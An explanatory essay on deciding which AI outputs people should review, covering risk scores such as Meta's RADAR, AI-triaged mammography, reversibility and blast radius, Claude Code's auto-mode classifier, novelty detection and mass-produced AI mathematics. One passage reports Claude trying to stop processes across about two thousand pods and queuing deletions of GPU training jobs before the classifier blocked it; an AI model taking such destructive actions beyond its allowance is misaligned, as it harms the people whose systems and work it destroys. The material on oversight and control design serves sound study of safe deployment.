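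The minimum number of changes matters a great deal. At the incident rate in Meta's 2024 test data, an average source would have about an 84% chance of landing 100 changes without an incident. Even a source that caused incidents 3% of the time would do so about one time in twenty. It takes nearly 1,800 clean changes to be reasonably sure that a runbook is safer than average. Reverts and rejections are probably more common than incidents, so they should expose a bad runbook sooner. If someone changes the model behind the runbook, its history is no longer much of a guide.

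RADAR then applies percentile thresholds to the current Diff Risk Score. P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest 50%. The default for human-written changes is P5. In the organisations that have adopted RADAR most fully, approved runbooks with good records get P50 and other AI sources get P20, although one organisation effectively ignores the score for automated changes. A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. If Meta recalculates the ranks as new changes arrive and the agents all get worse, half of their changes will still pass P50.

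An AI reviewer reads the remaining changes. It looks for signs of safety, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as bugs, security holes or large structural changes. It can approve a change only if it puts every part in a safe category and reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. Stated confidence tracks correctness poorly elsewhere, so an 8 shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that the change is safe. The search for risk signals may be more useful than the confidence threshold, since it resembles the bug hunt that helped some of Kaddour and colleagues' models.

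Automated tests and other fixed checks must also pass. An approved change from an automated source then waits for a set time before landing, and a person can still reject it. A human author can land a verified change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets a stricter standard, RADAR waives the later review too.

The shop's refund fix would probably need human review, because it changes what happens to customers' money in code that has already gone wrong once. The same agent's deletion of an unused refund button might be merged without anyone reading it.

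### What the results establish

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, reviewing about 25,000 a day at its peak. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it landed are reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and cause incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. A system that freely approved dangerous changes would not have rates this low, but they don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as a person does.

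RADAR picks changes that look safe, so these should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In the 2024 figures, 88.5% of incidents came from the half of changes that the fine-tuned model rated riskier and 11.5% from the safer half, so the safer half had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate before RADAR existed. The eligibility rules, the AI reviewer's list of safe categories and any improvement in the score since then would widen the gap. Selection quite possibly accounts for most of the fiftyfold difference.

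The denominators also make RADAR look better. The paper counts incidents per change *reviewed*, and RADAR did not land 38% of those. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes it landed, the ratios per landed change would be about 1/31 for incidents and just over 1/2 for reverts.

A fair test would take changes that RADAR would approve, send a random half of them to human reviewers, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. The paper has no such comparison. The closest evidence, given in a footnote, is that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. That is reassuring, but the experts knew how each case had turned out and worked for the company that built the system.

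The trial would have to be large because incidents are rare. Suppose other changes cause incidents 0.1% of the time and RADAR's cause them at a fiftieth of that rate. RADAR's 535,290 changes would then have caused about 11 incidents. To have an 80% chance of noticing if one form of review doubled RADAR's rate, Meta would need well over a million changes in each group. At 25,000 a day, it could collect them in about three months. Most other companies could not, and would have to compare reverts instead, or the faults that reviewers find in the changes sent to them.

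Adams and colleagues also say that loosening the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile did not make RADAR less safe. This may be true, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it. The paper gives revert and incident ratios for the whole set of changes, not separately for before and after the threshold was loosened, and other rules may have changed at the same time.

The claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right, since a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. Part of the difference may be because RADAR handles simpler changes. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spend in review, which is mathematically possible.

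A single example in the paper explains the score's promise and its limits better than the headline ratios do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the Diff Risk Score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Imagine 100,000 changes, of which 100 are bad:

| | Changes | Bad changes | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
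| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

If a full reading takes half an hour and always finds the fault, reviewers need 83 hours to find each bad change in the flagged group and 1,125 hours in the other. An hour spent reading flagged changes therefore finds more than thirteen times as many bad changes as an hour spent on the rest. Each unflagged change is low risk, but together they include 40 of the 100 bad changes, and nobody reads them. If the score caught only 42.3% of bad changes, the rate Abreu and colleagues measured, about 58 would go unread.

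### One reader or two

Breast cancer screening provides the best randomised evidence that a score can direct human reading. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that standard or a system in which an AI model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

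*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effect on workload and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those that screening did not find and that came to light before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the raw counts.

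| | AI-supported | Two readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new system would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, though a rise of up to 18% is still consistent with the data.

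The 76 extra cancers are harder to interpret, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers must be ones that would have taken more than two years to become apparent, and some might never have done harm. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest type of early cancer, where unnecessary treatment is the biggest worry. The next round of screening should help settle this.

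The trial also tested more than triage, because radiologists could see the score and the AI marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. The marks may explain much of the extra detection, and triage may explain much of the saved work. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is now running the AI on the other group's images to see how the scores affected the radiologists.

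The score separated high-risk from low-risk cases far better than anything in software does. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The 7% of mammograms that scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found, while the 30,464 that scored 7 or less accounted for six.

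These counts leave out the cancers that nobody found at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* includes interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The highest-scoring 10% of mammograms contained 92.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of the MASAI software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. Some interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening. Still, a team that tests its risk score only on faults its reviewers caught will overestimate how well the score detects faults.

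### From mammograms to AI outputs

MASAI makes it much more believable that a score can cut human reading nearly in half without an obvious rise in missed faults. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so a software team should be careful about extending the result. It supports cutting a second reading or replacing a full reading with a shorter one. The trial did not test going from one reader to none, as RADAR does.

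The mammography score also had better training data. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with cancers confirmed by biopsy, and most of the cancers that screening missed later appeared in Swedish cancer registries. By contrast, people may never notice a faulty report or a slightly wrong calculation, and then they can't add it to the training data.

Breast tissue also looks much the same from one year to the next, and tumours don't adapt to the scoring system, whereas AI outputs change with every new model. If small changes get approved quickly, developers will tell their agents to make small changes, and small size will become a less reliable sign that a change is safe. A risk score's good results from last year therefore deserve less trust in AI work than they would in a hospital, though I don't think this makes such scores useless.

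Even with a very good score, someone still has to decide whether low-scoring cases are worth reviewing. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, double reading of the top-scoring group took about 33 minutes per cancer found, and single reading of those that scored 7 or less took about 100 hours per cancer found. Whether to spend those 100 hours depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does. The harm from a missed fault in an AI output varies far more than the harm in screening, which is at least of one general kind.

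## Judging stakes: damage, reach and reversibility

A team reviewing AI outputs usually has to estimate a loss that has never happened, whereas a hospital can look up what late diagnoses did to past patients. The team's estimate depends on how much damage a fault would do to each person or system it affects, how many it would affect, how soon someone would notice, and how much of the damage people could then repair.

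*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use to calculate the expected loss on a loan. The formula multiplies the chance of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose, and the amount at risk. For an AI agent, these become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within its reach. The severity term accounts for recovery, which is the chance that someone detects the harm times the chance that they can then repair it. If those chances are 90% and 80%, people recover 72% of the damage on average. If the chance of detection falls to 30% and the chance of repair stays at 80%, they recover only 24%.

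An action's reach is easy to underestimate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, distinguishes the people, files and services an action directly touches from those that depend on whatever it changes. If forty programs use a file, a faulty edit to that file can affect all forty.

### One edit in two places

Suppose an agent changes one line of the online shop's code so that prices round down to a whole dollar. If the line is in an analyst's scratch file, it makes the bars in a chart of last week's sales slightly too short, and the analyst spends ten minutes fixing them. The same change in the payments system undercharges customers by an average of 50 cents on 20,000 orders a day.

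| Where the line runs | When someone notices | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scratch file | At any time | $15 |
| Payments system | After an hour | $420 |
| Payments system | After a day | $10,000 |
| Payments system | After 30 days, in the monthly accounts | $300,000 |

Restoring the old line takes a minute in every case, but the shop can't easily charge customers again for past orders. Most of the loss comes from the delay in noticing the fault. The team can estimate that delay by asking who or what would reveal the fault. Overcharged customers would complain within hours, but undercharged customers probably wouldn't, so the monthly accounts might be the first sign.

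### What counts as undoing something

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for those that nobody can take back. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever took the action can put that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

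A backup that only an administrator can restore fails the second condition, and an email that a customer has read fails the third. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a file does not retract a published release, and that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data someone has already copied. It recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command that performs it.

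Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased work that a colleague had added since. Dropping a database table that an agent had created could delete a row that someone else had added to it, while leaving the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted. So a fault that people notice late is harder to undo safely, and it has also had longer to do harm.

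People disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents can use, and assigned R4 to more than half of the tools that change anything. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI model proposed most of these ratings and Sufi approved those in batches, so the ratings were not independent. Some of the gap came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change. Still, the imbalance suggests that a team's first list of reversible actions will probably be too long.

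### Less damage, less reading

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". A team can often make an output more reversible instead of reading it more closely. Version control lets people go back to earlier versions of the code. A staged release gives a change to a few customers before the rest. Delayed execution leaves time to cancel, as when a bank holds a transfer for an hour.

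The formula for dividing review time shows how much reading these measures can replace. With two hours to review four changes, the shop's best plan was to spend 1.64 hours on the card payment code, where a fault would cost $500,000. Suppose the shop first releases that code to a tenth of its customers, and any fault shows up at that stage. A fault would then cost $50,000, and the best plan would be to spend 0.68 hours on the payment code and the rest on other changes. The expected loss remaining after review would fall from about $3,340 to about $920, with no extra reading.

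But a staged release helps only if someone can spot the fault before the full release. If the shop gave the faulty rounding code to 1% of customers for a day, it would lose $100 instead of $10,000. If those customers placed about 200 orders, and the value of an order typically varies by $30, the average would vary by about $2 by chance, which would hide a 50-cent drop. The shop would see nothing wrong and release the code to everyone. A program that compared each charge with the listed price could find the fault within the first few orders.

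*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reach and reversibility in a rule for GuardedAct, a system that repairs server failures. Each proposed action gets a score of

1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

where B is the action's blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions considered in the same incident, and r is how easily people can undo that type of action. By default, an action that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and anything lower goes to a person. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90, so it always passes. Restarting a server has an r of 0.10, so it passes only if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest.

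Scoring reach relative to B_max, the reach of the broadest option, hides differences in absolute scale. A restart that affects 4 servers when the broadest option affects 10 scores 0.64, the same as one that affects 4,000 servers when the broadest option affects 10,000. Measuring reach on a fixed scale, such as the number of customers affected, would avoid this.

### What Claude Code lets through

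Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Its auto mode asks far less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions the user has narrowly pre-approved | None | Reading changes nothing, and the user has accepted the rest |
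| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None | People can review the edits through version control |
| 3 | Commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere | A separate AI model, called the classifier | These could do lasting damage or affect other people |

The second tier depends on someone using version control as intended. If a person reads the finished pull request, letting each edit through carries little risk. If the team merges it unread, people can still restore the old code, but only after the fault appears. Version control also can't restore a file that nobody has committed.

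Anthropic's current documentation adds exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even inside the project folder, and the first read outside the folder normally requires the user's permission. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The command is harmless if the folder has no unsaved work, but otherwise it could destroy a day's work.

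By default, the classifier blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to production feature flags, which turn parts of a live product on or off. Someone can reverse a flag change in seconds, but it can still be high-stakes because it may affect every customer until then.

The original default rules blocked an agent from pushing code straight to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow it unless the content breaks another rule, but they are stricter about branches whose names suggest that code goes live from them, such as "production". A company that immediately releases everything on its main branch should add a rule requiring a person to approve these pushes.

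### Plans and permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets the direction for a whole task, so the gap could mean people pay more attention when more is at stake.

The higher rejection rate for plans could also mean that more plans need changing. If 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests had something wrong with them, perfectly attentive users would reject them at those rates. Many plan rejections may also be ordinary editing rather than a sign of a fault, because the option that turns a plan down is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change.

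The two rates are also based on units of very different size. If a task involved 16 permission requests and the user had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one rejection would be 39%. Users might therefore object about as often per task in both cases.

Inattention probably explains part of the low rejection rate for permission requests, since people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers. But Anthropic can't tell how large that part is from the rejection rates alone, without knowing how many plans and requests deserved rejection. Reviewers still have good reason to spend more time on plans, because correcting one can prevent many bad actions.

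### Severity in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in manual and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
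| 7 | Damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

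This is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people chose which mode to use. Careful engineers may have kept manual approval for live systems, where level 7 harm is possible, and used auto mode for work that could do little damage. But auto mode also lets Claude work for longer stretches, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and makes auto mode's lower rate more impressive.

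The percentages also leave out sessions that nobody flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions. The published rates would then mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto sessions. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't check this or calculate a margin of error.

The model's grading adds more uncertainty. If the model wrongly gave 2% of sessions a 7 or higher, most of the auto mode figure would be error. The grades also depend on whether approving an action counts as having "asked" for it, which matters much more in manual mode. A better test would assign users to a mode at random and have people who don't know the mode check a sample of the grades.

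A 0 to 10 scale is useful for sorting, but a team can't use its scores directly in the formula for expected loss, because a 10 isn't necessarily just 43% worse than a 7. The shop might put a 7 at $50,000 and a 10 at $20 million, which is 400 times as much. A team that wants to multiply stakes by fault probability should first give each level a rough cost.

### When the unit is too small

A team that scores each output separately can miss large risks. Suppose the shop's agents make 2,000 small changes, each with a 1% chance of a fault that would cost $200. The expected loss is $2 per change, so spending half an hour reading any one of them would be a waste.

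If the changes are unrelated, about 20 will be faulty and the shop will lose about $4,000. Reading each change still isn't worthwhile, but a new automated test that caught most of the faults would be, if it cost less than the losses it prevented.

Now suppose one script made all 2,000 changes, and they are either all right or all wrong. The expected loss is still $4,000, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $400,000. As with the shared function that ten changes relied on, the team should score the batch as one output and read the script carefully.

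The true loss could be higher than $400,000, because a change that is easy to undo once may be hard to undo 2,000 times. If each one takes ten minutes, undoing them all takes 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person, and the faults not yet fixed keep doing damage during that time.

Anthropic describes a near miss during a long internal session, when Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which programs run on a shared computer cluster. Stopping a process on just one pod might have looked routine. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

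Some of auto mode's rules now depend on how broadly a command selects its targets. By default, the classifier blocks an agent from deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern or age instead of by name. It also blocks commands that would affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster.

A sequence of actions can also be worse than any one of them. Reading a customer list and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both could send the list to a stranger. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of linked commands as a single action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves the top level of its severity scale for sequences in which each completed action is more serious than the last, such as copying data out and then deleting it.

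Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read data, the rule required approval for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, so the advantage may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

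An agent's risk of causing harm grows with the number of steps it takes, even if the steps are unrelated. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes this increase as more than proportional, but its formula gives slightly less than double the risk for twice the steps. A team that approves an agent's steps one by one should also set a limit on the risk of the whole run.

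### Stakes set by rule

Laws and standing policies can set the stakes in advance, so that nobody has to estimate them for each output. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control, or in products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

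Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that oversight is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

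These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

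Neither article generally requires a person to read every output, so a company with a high-risk system will have to choose which ones to review. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An agent that fixes bugs for an online shop would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

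The US National Vulnerability Database sets priorities for individual reports. The database lists security flaws in software, and staff at NIST, the US standards agency, add details such as severity scores and affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to three groups, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists:

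- flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, which staff aim to process within one business day of their addition to an official list
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data

Staff can apply these criteria before analysing a flaw. A detailed severity score would be a better guide to the stakes, but producing one is part of the work NIST is trying to ration. A review team has the same problem if it must read an output closely to decide whether to review it in depth. It can avoid this by using facts that a program can look up, such as whether a change affects payments, customer records or access rights.

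Such simple criteria miss things. A flaw in software that only hospitals use, for example, could be very serious but meet none of them. NIST acknowledges that it may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets anyone request analysis of a low-priority report by email. A review team could likewise let any colleague request a full reading of an output that its rules would skip.

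## Recognising outputs unlike those seen before

Rules about payments or customer records cover only the kinds of output their writers anticipated. When an agent starts a kind of work nobody has reviewed before, the rules may not cover it, and the work's risk score may be low without justification.

Suppose the online shop's reviewers have read 400 changes to its product pages and found faults in 20. A score of 5% for the next change is based on that record, and the true rate for such changes is probably between 3% and 8%. The first AI-written change to the warehouse robot's controls might also score 5%, because it is short and touches only one file, but the model that produced the score was built without any data on how robot changes turn out. An output can score low because it resembles many sound ones, or only because it doesn't resemble the faulty ones. Novelty is a separate criterion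 because it helps a team tell these cases apart.

Reviewing a novel output is also worth more than the loss it prevents if similar outputs will follow. If a fifth of robot changes were faulty, the first ten would all be sound about 11% of the time, and the first twenty about 1%. Reviewing the first ten or twenty can therefore show roughly how much attention the next few hundred need.

### Distance, disagreement and firsts

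One way to detect novelty is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text or code. Items with similar content get similar lists. The numbers work like map coordinates, except that there are usually hundreds or thousands of them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each change is described by only two numbers. The shop's reviewers have read three payment changes, at (8, 1), (7, 2) and (9, 1). A new refund change at (8, 2) is 1 unit from the nearest of these, and a robot change at (1, 9) is 9.2 units from the nearest.

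With more records, a team would average the distance to perhaps the five nearest reviewed outputs, since a single odd output on file would be enough to make the next one like it look familiar. To set a cut-off, it can calculate the same average for every output already reviewed and flag a new output if its average is higher than 95% of theirs. The comparison should include only outputs that people have reviewed, because 500 unread robot changes would otherwise make each other look ordinary.

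A second method is to check how much several models disagree. The shop could train five risk models, each on a different random part of its records. For a product page, they might estimate fault probabilities of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%, because the records constrain the estimates closely. For a robot change, they might give 1%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 30%, a spread that warns reviewers the change may be unlike those in the records. But models trained on similar records can agree and be wrong. If none of them can represent the fact that some code moves a heavy machine, they will all treat the robot change as a short, harmless edit.

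In the simplest method, a program records which tools, tasks and data sources reviewers have already seen an agent use, and sends a person any output that involves a new one. The reviewer can see at once why they received the output. However, this rule misses new combinations of familiar parts, and covering them all could require many reviews, since 20 tools, 15 tasks and 10 data sources make 3,000 combinations. The shop could limit the rule to combinations that matter, such as customer data with a tool that sends messages outside the company. It should also review more than the first example of each, because even if a fifth of robot changes were faulty, the first would have an 80% chance of being sound.

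Ren, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested embedding distance on language models that summarise and translate. Distance detected unfamiliar material better than the probabilities the models gave their own words. Those probabilities were a reasonable guide to output quality on familiar material, but on unfamiliar material they were a much better guide when combined with distance.

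In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times and grouped its answers by meaning. Wide variation in meaning was a sign of error. This measure predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The method detects wrong answers rather than novel ones, and it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

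Both studies used models that are now old and outputs much simpler than an agent's work. A team can run a more relevant test on its own records by removing one kind of work from the reviewed set, such as every change to the login system, and counting how many of the removed items the detector flags as novel. The team should also count how many familiar items the detector flags, since a detector that flags everything would catch all the removed ones.

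### One reading from each group

A team can also compare outputs with each other. A clustering program groups outputs with similar embeddings and leaves those with no close neighbours on their own. If it sorts a week's 1,000 outputs into 40 groups and 25 isolated items, reviewers can read one output from each group and every isolated item. At half an hour each, these 65 outputs take 32.5 hours to read, which fits within a forty-hour review budget.

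Those 65 readings include at least one output of every kind the program found. If the team had picked 65 outputs at random, it would have read one or two of the isolated items on average and missed any given group of five about 71% of the time.

But a reviewer who reads only one output from a group can't tell how much the outputs in it vary. Suppose six of the 60 bug fixes in a group are faulty. A reviewer who reads one at random has a 10% chance of finding a faulty one, and would need to read 19 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The shop's faulty refund fix could easily be in a group like this, because it adds a check before an action, as dozens of sound fixes do.

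Reading one output is enough to check a whole group when every member is right or wrong for the same reason, as with 2,000 changes made by one script. So it makes sense to group outputs by origin where possible, and by resemblance only when they have no common source. In a mixed group, reading the output with the highest stakes usually prevents more loss than reading one at random, but the team learns less about the others.

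The number of groups also depends on how similar outputs must be for the program to group them. With a stricter setting, the same 1,000 outputs might form 150 groups, and the team would run out of time. With a looser one, they might form ten, with refund fixes in the same group as page layouts. The team can choose a setting that fits the time it has, but it will then see only the differences between groups.

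### Ordinary faults and unusual wording

Most faults may be in familiar outputs. Suppose a week's outputs include 950 familiar ones, of which 3% are faulty, and 50 novel ones, of which 20% are faulty. A reviewer finds one fault for every five novel outputs read, compared with one for every 33 familiar ones. Reading all the novel outputs is a good use of time, but it catches only 10 of about 39 faults.

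Detectors also flag outputs that are unusual only on the surface. An agent might write its comments in Portuguese or rename every variable, and the embedding could change a lot even though the program behaves exactly as before. Removing comments and standardising the layout before computing the embedding helps. Asking another model to summarise each change in plain words also helps, but the summary may leave out the one strange line that a reviewer needed to see.

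A change of model can make the detector flag almost everything. Suppose the shop's cut-off flags 50 outputs a week, and the agents then switch to a model that writes longer code in a different style. The detector might flag 600 outputs the next week, but the team has time to read only 80. Raising the cut-off until only 80 remain would favour the outputs with the strangest style. It would be better to start by grouping the 600 and reading some from each group. The outputs they read would also give the detector new examples to compare against.

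When a new model sets off many flags, some concern is justified, because its faults may differ from the old model's. How a team should respond when all its outputs change is a larger question than whether one output is unusual.

### 722 papers in one day

In research, an output unlike any before it may be the most valuable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) recounts that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems in mathematics and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

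Nobody could read all the solutions, and many mathematicians began with their own fields. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their first responses. Xiaolei Wu went to the group theory section, found almost all the field's major open problems there, and only later looked at topology. Henry Wilton named three results to care about, counted at least ten more, and expected checking and digesting them all to take months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's similar list, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), included the answer to a question he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007.

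Volunteers soon organised the work in a similar way. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced a site for improving the papers' explanations and citations, and asked potential reviewers which subject categories suited them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that when OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, it had already given them to expert "shepherds".

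Choosing by field is sensible because specialists find faults fastest in work they know, but an important result may wait a long time if few people work in its field. Grouping by field can also hide connections. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised a technique from Sauer's own research in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Grouping the papers by method rather than subject would have put those solutions together. An embedding has the same limitation, since its training determines which kinds of similarity it captures.

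Leech and colleagues instead assessed individual results by their significance, originality and whether they make further work possible. They say the zeta result would have unprecedented significance if true, but quote a reader who found "nothing much" original in it. Four other papers in the release cite that result, and a 62-page paper on determining which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers. A mistake in a paper that others rely on would spread to them, so such papers deserve an early check even if their own subject seems minor.

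### What a proof checker leaves to people

Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the number as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms, and nobody needs to read the argument to know whether it is valid.

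Someone still has to follow the reasoning in a proof without this check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of an earlier set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review. By 8 October, the company had removed three of the new papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct version is "for every number N, there is a prime p such that p is larger than N and p + 2 is also prime". A careless author might write "for every number N, there is a prime p such that, if p is larger than N, then p + 2 is also prime". The second version is trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a one-line proof of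 it, but that proof wouldn't help establish whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

Checking the statement usually takes far less reading than checking the proof. The zeta paper is 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A statement's length can be misleading, though, because the reader must also check any new definitions it uses. The zeta statement uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. Four days after the October release, they also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

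AI systems have quickly improved at translating ordinary mathematics into formal proofs. In May, Meta published what it described as a formalisation of 26 textbooks, but it was full of errors. By November, Quanta Magazine had reported that independent experts were satisfied with several much harder projects, including one on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. The company behind that project found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers during the work. As such checks become routine, mathematicians can spend less of their reading time checking whether a proof is valid and more of it understanding what the proof means.

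Understanding a valid proof can still take a lot of work. One of the October papers, which has a Lean proof, settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper unreadable on first reading without AI help, with confusing citations and a bizarre new construction at its centre. Nobody needed to read the paper to know that the conjecture is true, but Aaronson argues that people who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do new things, including practical ones.

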